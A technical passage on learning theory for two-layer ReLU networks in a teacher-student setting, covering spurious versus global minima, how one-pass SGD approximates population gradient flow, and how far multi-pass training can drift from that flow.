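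The wrong solutions below the threshold have been called spurious minima, but they have zero empirical risk, so they are global minima in the sense used here. Gradient flow from a random start always reaches zero empirical risk when the student has at least d neurons. Too little data therefore causes poor predictions on new inputs but does not make training get stuck.

Extra width also reduces the data gradient descent needs. For a teacher with one neuron, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite simulations in which a one-neuron student needed about 7d examples, compared with 2d for the wide student.

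### Fresh examples and repeated passes

In one-pass training, the current weights depend only on earlier examples, so each new example is independent of the weights. Each update is therefore a gradient step on the population risk plus zero-mean noise.

In one-pass training, small steps average out the gradient noise. In the coordinates of the standard problem, the gradient on one example has a squared length of order d. A step of size η moves the weights by order η along the slope, while the noise adds order η²d to their squared length. The noise is negligible if η is much smaller than 1/d, and Huang and colleagues show that in this limit one-pass training follows the gradient flow of the population risk. Smaller steps require more data. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.0001, following the flow for 20 units of time uses 200,000 examples.

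The local minima of the population risk then attract one-pass training just as they do gradient flow. So with 17 teacher and 17 student neurons, fresh data would not prevent the failures that Huang and colleagues found in about 87% of runs. Fresh data do remove the traps that exist only in a sample. For example, a neuron whose kink is 4 units from the origin may be dead on a fixed dataset of 10,000 Gaussian points, but with fresh inputs it activates about once every 32,000 examples.

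From the second pass over the dataset on, the weights are no longer independent of the examples, because earlier steps already used them. If each step picks an example at random from the stored dataset, the average step follows the negative gradient of L̂, not of L. Small steps then follow the gradient flow of the empirical risk, whose surface has creases and narrow minima.

From the same start, the two flows stay close for a while. If the gradients differ by at most g, and the population gradient changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, the weights are at most

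g (e^(ℓT) − 1)/ℓ

apart after time T. This bound is useful only for short runs, because it grows exponentially. Near a population saddle, the population gradient can be smaller than g, and the individual data points then determine which way the weights move and whether they stop.
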